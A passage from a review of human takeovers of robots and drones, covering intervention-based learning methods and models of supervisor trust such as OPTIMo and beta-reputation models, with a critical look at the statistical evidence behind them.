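| APEX | Ignored | Imitated until newer commands replace them |
| HG-DAgger | Not imitated | Imitated permanently |
| Sirius | Discarded as mistakes | Given half the total weight |
| RLIF | Penalised | Kept as ordinary experience |
| HIL-SERL | Kept as ordinary experience | Kept, and sampled more often |
| Physical Intelligence | Labelled by predicted progress | Always labelled "positive" |

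Suppose the vehicle is following the gravel road correctly when a nervous passenger takes over beside the ditch and steers the same course. APEX changes almost nothing, because its settings already reproduce the passenger's commands. Sirius discards two seconds of good driving. RLIF, an earlier reinforcement learning method, penalises the approach to the ditch. If the road runs past the ditch, the vehicle can avoid the penalty only by stopping or leaving the road.

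If the passenger changes goal and turns off toward the wheel tracks, APEX can follow the new target immediately. But a method that stores every correction ends up with two conflicting answers for the same junction, unless the data also record where the passenger wanted to go.

Few researchers have checked these assumptions against real takeovers. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They trained a separate system to estimate V(s), which is higher the closer the robot is to success. When people took over, the robot's latest action was no worse than at other times, but V(s) had stopped rising, or had fallen, over a longer stretch. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) also reports that novices waited for clear signs, such as the robot stopping or failing to make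 progress. Blaming the action immediately before a takeover, or a fixed two-second window, may therefore miss where the trouble began.

The corrections also scored worse than full demonstrations by the same kind of human, and they often used a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Either grasp can work, but a robot that imitates a mixture of the two may reach for a point between them.

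Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as hints about what to try. Their method gives a bonus b to every step under human control and keeps two estimates of future reward:

Q_task(s, a) ≈ r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Q_hint(s, a) ≈ r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, γ discounts later rewards, and b is zero whenever the robot is in control. The policy follows Q_hint, but the bonus never enters Q_task. If it did, it would spread back to the steps before the takeover, and the robot would learn to get into trouble because takeovers earn a bonus.

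With two real robot arms, this method put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, but the same training without the bonus never did. In a pouring task it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 3 of 10, but that is too few trials to be sure of a difference. HIL-SERL's learning method, which had achieved perfect scores in 2024, failed to learn within the training budget in several of these comparisons. Success rates from different laboratories depend heavily on the tasks and the time allowed.

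*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions (2025)* found that how well HIL-SERL learned also depended strongly on when operators took over, and it sets out a protocol for them. After the robot has gone badly wrong, operators should let it explore until the attempt times out, and after five failed attempts in a row, they should demonstrate the whole task. Luo and colleagues also warn against long takeovers that finish the job, particularly early in training, because the system then overestimates how promising the robot's position was. A supervisor with boxes to ship would probably step in early and finish the job. Xu proposed that people should be able to concentrate on the work without thinking about how the robot learns, and these methods don't yet allow that.

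Knowing the cause of a takeover makes the data much more useful. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model on takeovers and on the second before each one. They paired that period, which Sirius discards, with a written warning, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision. The model scored 89.72 on a simulated driving benchmark, 4.93 points more than the model they started from, and kept a wider margin before collisions. But the "supervisor" was a program with perfect knowledge of the simulation, and it took over only for three predefined reasons, which provided labels that human drivers don't supply.

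A robot can try to infer the reason instead. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, did this for people who physically push a robot arm toward a different target. If all targets are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives

P(goal | time of correction, robot's path) ∝ P(time of correction | goal, robot's path)

An early push makes it less likely that the person wanted the target the arm was already approaching. Adding the timing of the push to its position and direction helped the robot identify the intended target as soon as the correction began, but did little to help it determine the exact position. This works only if the robot's hypotheses include the right kind of goal. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections (2020)* proposes that when none of the hypotheses explains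 a correction well, the robot should lower its confidence in all of them and avoid drawing a strong conclusion.

The absence of a takeover is also ambiguous. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, found that people supervising a robot that usually failed often withheld corrections it needed. This is a problem for systems that treat uncorrected behaviour as good. It also complicates the decision to stop training. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses a falling takeover share as a sign that its cloth-folding robot needs fewer new corrections. A supervisor who had given up on the robot would also take over less often, so the robot also needs testing without a supervisor.

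## Why do supervisors take over, and why too often or too rarely?

When supervisors decide whether to take over, they judge themselves as well as the robot. In 1992, Lee and Moray analysed how people running a simulated industrial plant responded to faults. They proposed that operators compare their trust in the automatic controllers with their self-confidence, meaning their confidence that they could do the job by hand. If T is trust and C is self-confidence, measured on the same scale, the operator

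takes over if C > T, and leaves the automation running if T > C.

Suppose one supervisor puts T at 0.7 and C at 0.8, while another puts them at 0.5 and 0.3. By this rule the first takes over and the second doesn't, even though the first trusts the robot more. Ranking the two supervisors' trust by counting takeovers would therefore give the wrong order.

Experimental support for the rule is mixed. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* describes one study in which only the gap between trust and self-confidence predicted reliance. A later study, with a higher level of automation, did not reproduce Lee and Moray's pattern. In that study, trust depended on how the system behaved, while self-confidence depended on the operators' own history, such as whether they had caused accidents, and was unaffected by the system's reliability. If the same is true of people who supervise robots, improving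 a robot raises their trust in it but doesn't change their self-confidence, so a very self-confident supervisor may keep steering a robot they know to be good.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the two mistakes their usual names: misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is rejecting it when it would help. In a supervisor-worker team, misuse means taking over too rarely and disuse means taking over too often. Lee and See give an example of each in *Trust in automation*. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

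Supervisors take over too often if they step in when the chance of an error is below the break-even threshold calculated earlier, because those takeovers waste time. But supervisors have to estimate that chance, and *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) attributes some misuse and disuse to people misjudging how well automatic or manual control would work. Other cases occur because people don't notice that they have a choice.

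People also judge a robot's reliability before they have seen enough evidence, as participants did when they watched a simulated robot arm in virtual reality (Bruder and Welch, 2024, *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes*). Small samples can easily mislead. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in its first five attempts, while one that succeeds 60% of the time has an 8% chance of completing all five.

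A supervisor whose estimate of a robot's reliability is right on average can still take over too often in some situations and too rarely in others. If a drone follows highways correctly 95% of the time and coastlines 65% of the time, but its supervisor expects 80% everywhere, the supervisor will tend to take over too often on highways and too rarely on coastlines. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in what the automation can do produce only small differences in trust.

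### When the robot fails

A group led by Holly Yanco at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, working with Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether the timing of a robot's failures matters. Participants took a real robot through a slalom course of labelled boxes. In autonomous mode the robot appeared to read its directions from the labels; in the other mode the participant chose the direction. The experimenters made the robot less reliable early, midway or late in a run. They also gave participants a second task and tied their pay to performance to encourage them to use the autonomous mode.

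Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, found that these drops in reliability changed people's trust, and also when and how often they switched modes. The researchers scheduled the drops and varied the order of the runs, so this is evidence that the drops caused the changes. On questionnaires after each run, trust fell most when the drop came midway or late.

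Those questionnaires did not show the damage from early failures. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), participants pressed buttons during the run to report changes in trust. The researchers measured the area under each person's trust curve, which reflects both how much trust someone had and for how long, and early failures clearly affected this measure. This is partly because of how the area is calculated. If a failure lowers trust by one point for the rest of a ten-minute run, it removes eight point-minutes when it happens after two minutes, but only two when it happens after eight. Still, a supervisor who loses trust early does spend longer distrusting the robot.

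Desai and colleagues also found that trust lagged behind changes in the robot's performance. Lewis and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Lee and Moray's plant, where trust reached its lowest point only after six trials with a continuing fault, then slowly recovered even though the fault remained. A supervisor may therefore take over too late when a robot gets worse and keep taking over for too long after it improves.

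In the same 2013 work, some participants saw an indicator of the robot's confidence. Yanco reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that the indicator made no difference to trust, but that people who saw it switched modes more often, divided control better and had a higher workload. If so, a designer can change how often people take over without changing how much they trust the robot. However, the 12 people without the indicator averaged 37 years old and the 16 with it averaged 22, so age or experience may explain some of the difference.

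### What people blame the robot for

In a first study of trust, Xu tested whether the cause of a failure matters. Thirty people from McGill's School of Computer Science, about half of them robotics researchers, supervised a simulated drone over farmland in sessions of less than a minute. The drone followed a straight road to an intersection, made a specified turn and continued along the new road. Xu told them beforehand that the software followed roads well but couldn't choose between them at an intersection. In three of the four conditions, Xu also altered the software's settings for ten seconds, which made it worse at telling the road from the fields.

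| Condition | When the software got worse | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | Never | Rose |
| Poor start | First ten seconds | Fell |
| Unexplained fault | Partway along the first road | Fell |
| Known limitation | From the intersection onward | Rose slightly |

Participants rated their trust on a sliding scale before and after each session. The poor start and the unexplained fault both lowered trust significantly compared with no failure, but the known limitation did not. The known limitation's effect on trust differed significantly from the unexplained fault's, but not from the poor start's.

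Xu concludes that people reasoned about blame and didn't hold the robot responsible for something they knew it couldn't do. Lewis and colleagues cite earlier research in which faults didn't necessarily reduce trust either when people knew about them in advance. But everyone in Xu's study received the same warning, so the study can't show what effect the warning had. The supervisor also had to steer at the intersection in every condition, which may have hidden part of the failure there. Warning only half of the participants would have distinguished between these explanations.

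Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, did vary what people knew. They sent 82 people on a virtual military mission with a robot that left the planned route. Trust fell when the robot gave no explanation but held steady when it explained the detour, and participants reported no extra workload from the explanation. Kox and colleagues suggest that supervisors who don't understand a sensible detour may take manual control, which would be disuse even though the robot hadn't failed. However, their results concern trust rather than takeovers.

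### Personal differences

Xu also concluded that supervisors' traits affected changes in trust much more than events did. Xu started with 52 possible predictors and repeatedly removed the weakest until 22 were left. Thirteen of these came from the surveys before and after the experiment, and covered things like age, driving experience and willingness to use a self-driving car. Together they were far more strongly related to changes in trust than the seven session measures that were left, such as tracking accuracy and takeover frequency.

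This probably overstates the importance of personality. With only 30 people, 13 facts about each person nearly identify that person, so any quirk in someone's ratings can appear in the model as an effect of their traits. Some of the "traits" were also mental workload ratings that people gave at the end, so the sessions could have influenced those ratings.

Xu's simpler analysis of the same ratings gives a more even result. Its F statistics, which compare the variation due to a factor with the leftover variation, were 16.61 for the four conditions and 2.35 for the 30 people. We can calculate from these that the conditions accounted for about 24% of the variation in trust changes and differences between people for about 33%. But the 30 people's averages would differ somewhat by chance even if everyone were alike, and after allowing for that, the two contributions are about equal.

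*Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) cites a meta-analysis whose result is the opposite of Xu's, with robot-related factors having the largest effect on trust and human-related factors the smallest. Both results can be right, because how much a factor explains depends on how much it varies, and Xu's drone was unreliable for ten seconds at most.

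Supervisors differ a great deal in how much they initially trust a robot. Before each session, Xu asked participants to rate a robot they had not yet seen in action. These ratings varied strongly from person to person but hardly at all with the order of the sessions. A new supervisor's initial trust is therefore hard to predict.

### Trust and the supervisor's own actions

In the second McGill study, Xu scripted no failures. Twenty-one roboticists from seven Canadian universities supervised a simulated drone running APEX, the learning software described above. They completed ten sessions of about a minute each, over a highway, a forest path, a coastline and the shores of a fjord, and then the same routes again. Every five to ten seconds the gamepad vibrated to prompt them to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and they rated their trust after each session. Xu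 later fitted a model of trust to these data.

Trust ratings were strongly related to the share of the session in which people took over (F = 76.2), but only weakly to the rate of software failures (F = 3.02, p = 0.08). In 2012, Desai and colleagues had similarly found in a regression that participants tied trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

Nobody controlled when the takeovers occurred, so these results don't show that low trust caused them. A mistake that the supervisor saw but the software didn't detect could have both lowered trust and led to a takeover. People may also have remembered how much they had steered and concluded that they hadn't trusted the drone.

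On repeated routes, takeovers did not change significantly the second time (p = 0.14), but trust ratings clearly did. So even in the data with the strong link between trust and takeovers, trust could change without a detectable change in behaviour. The button presses were also unreliable, as several participants said they found it hard not to press "trust gained" or "trust lost" too quickly.

Errors by the robot may explain few changes of control. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed runs from the 2012 slalom experiment, in which an audio warning announced each wrong turn. Only 39 of the 400 mode switches followed a warning. The 400 include switches back to autonomous mode, which a wrong turn gives little reason to make. Even if only half of the switches were away from autonomy, and all 39 were among them, warnings preceded only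 about a fifth of the decisions to take more control.

Among people who did switch after warnings, those who had received more warnings trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more time in full autonomy (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suspect that people couldn't tell the robot's failures from their own and settled for the easier mode. A simpler possibility is that spending more time in autonomous mode led to more warnings, rather than the reverse, because that was the mode in which the robot made its navigation errors.

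### Choosing to delegate

Xu's definition of trust covers only competence, but people deciding whether to delegate also consider what the robot is trying to do. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues had 400 people play an online game with a drone that searched for targets in different weather. Before each search, the player could let the drone choose the location or give up three points to choose it themselves. The researchers varied the drone's capability and its tendency to take risks. In rain, for example, a capable drone succeeded in 83% of searches, while a less capable one always failed.

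These manipulations changed what players believed about the drones. On a scale from 0 to 1, players rated the capable drones 0.52 for capability on average and the less capable ones 0.29. They also recognised which drones took more risks.

Players' willingness to let a risk-taking drone choose depended on their own risk preference. Among players who preferred the safer option, the odds of delegating were about one-sixth as high for those fully convinced that the drone took risks as for those who entirely rejected the idea. Among players who preferred the riskier option, the odds were about nine times as high for those who were fully convinced. Overall trust still helped to predict delegation after Xie and colleagues accounted for beliefs about capability and intention, but a model that used only trust fitted much worse.

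This part of the evidence is correlational. In the searches, players also gave their ratings after deciding and seeing the result, so some may have adjusted them to fit what they had done.

Xie and colleagues also told half of the players that another person was choosing the drone's locations, although the same program chose them for everyone. These players reported higher trust but didn't delegate significantly more often. As with the confidence indicator on Yanco's robot, trust and control didn't change together.

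Delegating might itself build trust. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people to handle a simulated oil rig emergency with a robot assistant, which a researcher partly controlled from behind the scenes. In one round, participants chose which robots to send and where. In the other, they only approved the assistant's suggestions. The amount of control made no significant difference to trust overall. However, people who started with less control expected the assistant to make errors a median of 10% of the time, compared with 20% for those who started with more.

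Hastie and colleagues randomly assigned the order, so it could have caused this difference. But the difference appeared on only one of 14 questions, and they looked for it after the main comparison had found nothing. If the questions were independent and order had no effect, the chance of at least one reaching the usual 5% significance level would still be 51%. The result justifies a larger study but is not yet strong enough to justify withholding control from new supervisors.

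### Taking over for other reasons

Supervisors sometimes take over for reasons unrelated to trust. They may want to follow a different road, or they may need to correct a problem they caused. During the SL-Commander trials, one passenger turned the vehicle's camera to the right and down, so the software's settings no longer matched the camera's view. The passenger then steered briefly until the software adapted. A supervisor who fully trusts the software might also correct a drone's course after a gust of wind.

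Physical risk makes people more cautious. The passengers who took over beside the ditch had seen the vehicle drive well, but a rare error there could have hurt them. Lewis and colleagues report that people are less willing to use automation when bad consequences are more likely, and that after losing trust they take longer to start using it again when the risk is high. Risk can also make people more willing to use a robot if it keeps them out of danger. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a soldier who sends a robot to dispose of a bomb, no matter how confident the soldier is of doing it by hand.

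People may also leave a robot in control without trusting it. Lewis and colleagues say that high workload leads to overreliance. They also describe an experiment in which a robot guided people to a room by a roundabout route and then offered to lead them out during a staged fire emergency. Even participants who had rated it a poor guide followed it. In an earlier on-screen simulation of an evacuation, people who rated the robot as less trustworthy had been less likely to follow it, so simulation results may not predict what people do in a real building.

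The 2025 and 2026 user studies described earlier found that people also often withhold corrections from a robot that usually fails, and that novices wait for clear signs of trouble. A supervisor who waits may trust the robot, or may not recognize the early signs.

At the other extreme, some supervisors keep steering a competent robot. The scoring in the 21-person study discouraged takeovers, so steering without need lowered a supervisor's score. Those who steered anyway may have distrusted the software, wanted better performance than the scoring required, or enjoyed flying. Xu acknowledges that some people naturally favour manual control, especially when they are with the robot in person, and that the APEX robots couldn't distinguish this preference from distrust.

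Constant steering can also prolong distrust, because the supervisor sees less of what the robot would have done. The arrow showing the software's intended direction helps a little, but it doesn't show whether the drone would have stayed on course for the next minute. A short hands-off trial in a safe place would show that, which would help a supervisor who underestimates the robot. Someone who overestimates their own steering would need to see their results beside the robot's, and someone who just likes to drive might take over again as soon as the trial ended.

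## Can a robot infer trust from takeovers?

Supervisors take over for many reasons, so a single takeover is weak evidence of distrust. A robot can estimate trust better by combining many takeovers with other information, such as how well it has been working. In 2015, Xu and Dudek published a model that does this, called OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model). It represents trust as a hidden number between 0 and 1 and updates its estimate every few seconds. They first tested it on data from the 21-person study described above.

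### How OPTIMo works

OPTIMo divides the work into short windows, usually three seconds long. For each window k, it records the robot's performance p_k, the fraction of camera frames in which the software found a boundary to follow. (Xu's thesis defines p_k as the fraction in which the software failed, but its worked figures make sense only if p_k = 1 means the software found a boundary in every frame.) It also records whether the supervisor took over, whether the target changed, and anything the supervisor reported about their trust.

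The model first predicts trust from the robot's performance. If trust was t_{k−1} in the previous window, the prediction is

m_k = t_{k−1} + a₀ + a₁p_k + a₂(p_k − p_{k−1})

Here a₀ is a constant drift, a₁ weights current performance, and a₂ weights the change in performance. Since people don't follow the formula exactly, OPTIMo gives the new trust level t_k a bell-shaped distribution around m_k, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and cuts it off at 0 and 1.

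The model then compares each possible trust level with what the supervisor did. It takes the probability of a takeover to be

P(takeover) = S(b₀ + b₁t_k + b₂(t_k − t_{k−1}) + b₃g_k)

where g_k is 1 if the target changed and 0 if it didn't, and S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) converts any number into a probability. A high b₀ describes someone who tends to micromanage. If b₁ and b₂ are negative, low trust and falling trust both make a takeover more likely. The last term allows for takeovers that only show the robot a new target.

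The model also takes account of the button presses that reported changes in trust. Writing d for the change t_k − t_{k−1}, it uses

P("trust gained") = ε + (1 − 3ε)·S(κ(d − o))

P("trust lost") = ε + (1 − 3ε)·S(κ(−d − o))

and gives the remaining probability to "unchanged". The offset o is roughly how much trust must change before the person reports it, κ is how consistently they do so, and ε allows for mistaken presses. OPTIMo treats the trust ratings given after each session as noisy readings of t_k, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

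Instead of a single estimate, OPTIMo keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each of 300 trust levels. Bayes' rule updates it:

belief(t_k) ∝ ∫ P(evidence | t_k, t_{k−1}) · P(t_k | t_{k−1}, p_k, p_{k−1}) · belief(t_{k−1}) dt_{k−1}

At first, the model treats every trust level as equally likely. In each window, it shifts and spreads its previous belief according to the robot's performance, then gives more weight to the trust levels that best explain the takeovers and reports. It rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1 and uses it as the starting point for the next window, so the robot doesn't have to reprocess the whole history. The belief can develop two peaks when the evidence conflicts, for example if the robot keeps failing while an inattentive supervisor keeps pressing "trust gained".

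Ten of these numbers differ from person to person: the three a's, the four b's, o, κ and ε. Xu fitted them separately for each participant. The software held the numbers constant while it estimated how the person's trust had changed over the sessions, then adjusted the numbers to fit that estimate better, and repeated both steps until the numbers settled. Xu set the two standard deviations by hand, because fitting the first one tended to make the model overconfident.

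### One supervisor's model

For one participant, Xu gives the fitted values a₀ = −0.0089, a₁ = 0.0153 and a₂ = 0.0029. While the robot works well, this person's predicted trust rises by 0.0153 − 0.0089 = 0.0064 per window. In the first window of a failure it falls by 0.0089 + 0.0029 = 0.0118, and in each further failed window it falls by 0.0089. (The thesis's table of these values gives the window as 300 seconds, but the text gives three, which must be right because the sessions lasted about a minute.)

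A 30-second failure lowers trust by 0.092, and 42 seconds of good work restores it. Xu sees this as an example of the saying that trust is easy to lose and hard to regain, though the difference is modest.

The same person's takeover equation has b₀ = 131.2, b₁ = −157.1 and b₂ = −9,887. If trust is steady at 0.80 and the target hasn't changed, the sum is 131.2 − 125.7 = 5.5, which gives a takeover probability of 0.996. At a steady 0.87, the sum is −5.5 and the probability is 0.004. The model therefore has a sharp threshold near 0.835. But b₂ is so large that when trust is changing, the direction of the change matters far more than the level:

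| Situation | Trust | Change from previous window | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trust | 0.80 | 0 | 99.6% |
| Steady trust | 0.87 | 0 | 0.4% |
| Robot working well | 0.50 | +0.0064 | under 0.01% |
| Robot starts to fail | 0.99 | −0.0118 | almost 100% |

The model predicts that this supervisor will leave a half-trusted robot alone while it works well, and take over from an almost fully trusted one as soon as it fails. If so, a takeover is mainly evidence that trust has just dropped.

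Takeovers are most informative when the robot hasn't detected its own mistake. Suppose trust in the previous window was known to be exactly 0.87, and the software is finding a boundary in every frame but following the wrong one, as the Barbados drone did at the reef. Based on performance alone, the new estimate is 0.876. With this person's numbers, the model gives a takeover in such a window about an 8% chance. The estimate drops to about 0.867 if a takeover occurs and rises to 0.877 if it doesn't. A takeover therefore moves the estimate in the right direction, but by less than 0.01, so one takeover can't reveal a sudden collapse of trust.

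The sharp threshold may also be partly an artefact of the fitting. The software fits ten numbers to only about 100 windows from five one-minute sessions, and it can adjust its estimate of the person's hidden trust to match their takeovers.

### How accurate is OPTIMo?

Xu fitted each model to a participant's first five sessions and used it to predict their trust ratings after the last five. The error below is the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of the errors and gives extra weight to large ones. Xu also tested whether each person's predicted and actual ratings rose and fell together.

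| Method | Error | People with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo, three-second windows | 0.16 | 7 of 21 |
| OPTIMo, one window per session | 0.12 | 7 of 21 |
| Regression fitted to each person, using software failures | 0.32 | 2 of 21 |
| Regression fitted to everyone, with extra performance data | 0.14 | – |
| Running total of "gained" and "lost" presses | – | 8 of 21 |

The regressions follow Lee and Moray's approach of predicting trust from current and previous performance. OPTIMo clearly outperformed the regression fitted to each person, though each fit used only five ratings. The pooled regression had an advantage because it also used the fraction of frames in which the boundary was out of view, information a working robot wouldn't normally have.

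The correlations are less impressive. Xu used a 10% significance level, at which about two of the 21 people would show a significant correlation by chance. OPTIMo produced significant correlations for seven people, but simply adding up the button presses produced them for eight. Xu also reports that OPTIMo's correlations averaged about 0.9, but this average includes only the significant ones. With five ratings, a correlation has to be at least 0.81 to be significant in a two-sided test, so the average was bound to be high.

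The comparison also omits a baseline that guesses the same rating every time. Suppose a participant's last five ratings were 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. Guessing 0.7 every time would give an error of 0.12, as good as OPTIMo's better version. The real data may be similar. Xu reports an F statistic of 17.4 for differences between people, which implies that these differences accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in trust ratings, so a model that learned only each person's usual rating would explain much of it.

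OPTIMo's predictions of takeovers have the same problem. In a later study with 46 people, it correctly predicted 73% of the time whether a window would contain a takeover. Xu doesn't say how often takeovers occurred in that study, but in the 21-person study they came about 15 seconds apart, or once every five windows. At that rate, if each takeover overlapped one or two windows, always predicting "no takeover" would be right 60% to 80% of the time, so OPTIMo may have done no better than a constant guess.

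In the later study, OPTIMo predicted 58% of the button presses correctly. Xu compares its accuracy on this task with the 33% expected from picking among the three buttons at random. But participants had instructions to press "trust unchanged" by default, so always predicting that button could have scored well above 33%.

In the 46-person study, the model's error for trust ratings was 0.14, close to the earlier result even though these participants had less experience with robots. This suggests that the model works about as well for non-experts. But in both studies the model also used the button presses, which the software requested every few seconds. These tests therefore don't show how accurately a robot could estimate trust from performance and takeovers alone, as it would have to if its supervisor didn't want to keep answering questions.

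### Later models

OPTIMo's performance equation does not, by itself, make trust settle at a level that matches the robot's reliability. With the example participant's numbers, a robot that found the boundary in 70% of frames would gain a little trust in every window, and predicted trust would rise from 0.5 to 1 in about 14 minutes. At 50% of frames, it would fall from 0.5 to zero in 20 minutes. Takeovers and reports can pull the estimate back.

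Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, avoid this by keeping two running scores, α for successes and β for failures. Predicted trust is

t = α/(α + β)

Each success adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. Formally, trust follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and t is its mean. Suppose w_s = 20 and w_f = 50. If α = 100 and β = 50, trust is 0.67, and one failure lowers it to 0.50. If the person has seen ten times as much, with α = 1,000 and β = 500, the same failure lowers it only to 0.65. For a robot with constant reliability r, trust settles at

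r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

which is 0.78 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and 0.48 for one that succeeds 70% of the time.

Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones looking for threats and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, they estimated typical values from the other 38 people, then gave the model that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The model's error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's approach and 0.139 for OPTIMo. Guo and Yang removed OPTIMo's takeover evidence to put the three on equal terms. The comparison therefore supports their account of how performance affects trust, but it didn't test whether takeovers help to reveal trust.

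Guo and Yang also left out a simple baseline, such as repeating the person's latest rating. Recent ratings clearly helped, since the error rose from 0.059 when the model received every second rating to 0.085 when it received every 25th. The model didn't fit some people at all. Four reported almost no trust throughout, and others' ratings swung up and down without settling.

The beta model needs a clear success or failure at the end of each task, which a robot following a coastline doesn't have. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) extended the model to update at every step of a task. In the study, a robot arm carried a tile past an obstacle in 20 steps, and a neural network trained on a person's demonstrations of the task scored each step. Scores above a threshold increased α,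 lower scores increased β, and old experience gradually counted for less.

They compared this with the original beta model in five trials. The step-by-step version was slightly worse in the first two but much better in the last three, and its average error was 4.6 percentage points instead of 12.3. But they tested only one person, a 25-year-old man with technical experience. His rating changed only once in the five trials, from moderate to high distrust, so predicting that he would repeat his previous rating would have been right in three of the last four. He also gave ratings only at the end of each trial, so they couldn't check the estimates made during the trials, which the new method was meant to provide.

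People also differ in how strongly they react to good and bad work. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, modelled this with two separate equations, one for when the robots do better than a benchmark and one for when they do worse. Each has the form

T_{k+1} = A·T_k + B·P_k + G

where T is trust, P is recent performance relative to the benchmark, and A, B and G take different values in the two cases. Their 51 participants supervised a group of simulated robots searching for survivors, chose how widely the group should spread out, and reported changes in trust. About 59% responded similarly to good and bad work, 33% lost trust faster than they gained it, and 8% did the opposite.

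Williams and colleagues found that models fitted to individuals sometimes did worse on a new session than models shared by a group of similar people. This is a reasonable warning about OPTIMo, which learns from one person at a time. Their evidence is weak, though, because they compared the largest error in each group. The group with 8% of the participants contained about four people, and the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 51, whichever model is better. Also, in the model for the 33% group, good performance lowers trust, which suggests that the model may reflect something other than a response to performance.

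These three models predict how trust should respond to the robot's work rather than estimating it from takeovers, so they can't detect a supervisor who has lost trust for some other reason. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 models of trust between people and robots in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*. They argue that such models need to go beyond static performance measures and account for social processes such as reciprocity and trust repair.

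### Can takeovers identify trust?

OPTIMo uses takeovers as evidence of trust, on the assumption that trust affects takeovers. This isn't circular in itself. A thermometer works in a similar way, since heat makes the liquid expand, so its expansion indicates the temperature. But a thermometer must be calibrated against known temperatures, and researchers have no known levels of trust with which to calibrate OPTIMo.

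Without ratings or button presses, takeovers can't reveal how much someone trusts a robot. In the example above, the supervisor has b₀ = 131.2 and takes over at a steady trust of 0.80 but not at 0.87. Now imagine a second supervisor with b₀ = 52.65 whose trust is lower by exactly 0.5 throughout. For a trust of 0.30, the takeover equation gives

52.65 − 157.1 × 0.30 = 5.5

which is the same as before. At 0.37 it gives −5.5, again the same. The two people would take over equally often in every window, even though one trusts the robot far more and is simply quicker to interfere. Only their reports, or a moment when trust reaches 0 or 1, could tell them apart. Takeovers are better suited to tracking changes in trust, provided that the person's general tendency to interfere stays the same.

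Trust may not be necessary to predict takeovers. Apart from random variation, OPTIMo's trust is a weighted running total of the robot's performance. Predicting takeovers directly from that total would work equally well, with no reference to trust. To show that the hidden variable represents trust, researchers would have to show that adding takeover data improves predictions of trust ratings withheld from the model.

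Other states of mind can produce the same behaviour. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) studied 16 people driving a simulated car that could drive itself. The model fitted several of them well, and their use of the automation depended mainly on trust for some, on perceived risk for others, and on both for the rest. A robot that modelled only trust would record a loss of trust whenever a driver who was responding to risk became nervous.

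In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) tried to separate these influences. Twenty drivers switched the automation on and off as they pleased, and occasionally rated their trust, perceived risk and workload. For each driver, the software identified which of the three best predicted the use of the automation. For example, one driver was likely to use it when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65. The software calculated a range of values consistent with all the observations, rather than a probability for each level.

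The method predicted the use of automation fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.74 for predictions 15 seconds ahead and 0.82 for predictions 60 seconds ahead. A version that ignored new observations scored about 0.68, so watching what people do, and sometimes asking them how they feel, helps to predict what they will do next.

Its estimates of the states themselves were less reliable. For most drivers, at least 75% of their ratings were consistent with the calculated range, but some ranges were very wide. One driver's ratings always matched, but the range covered 38% of all possible values on average. If a state didn't affect whether a driver used the automation, the software couldn't track it from that behaviour, and the uncertainty in its estimate would grow until the driver gave another rating. The researchers also had to leave out three drivers who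 never switched during the period used for fitting, because they provided nothing to learn from. A robot would have the same problem with a supervisor who never takes over or one who never gives up control.

Constant steering can also prolong distrust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes people who could send a robot to deliver medicine or drive it themselves. Its model has two hidden levels of trust, low and high. In the model, someone with low trust had a 21% chance of moving to high trust after a successful autonomous delivery and no chance after a manual one.

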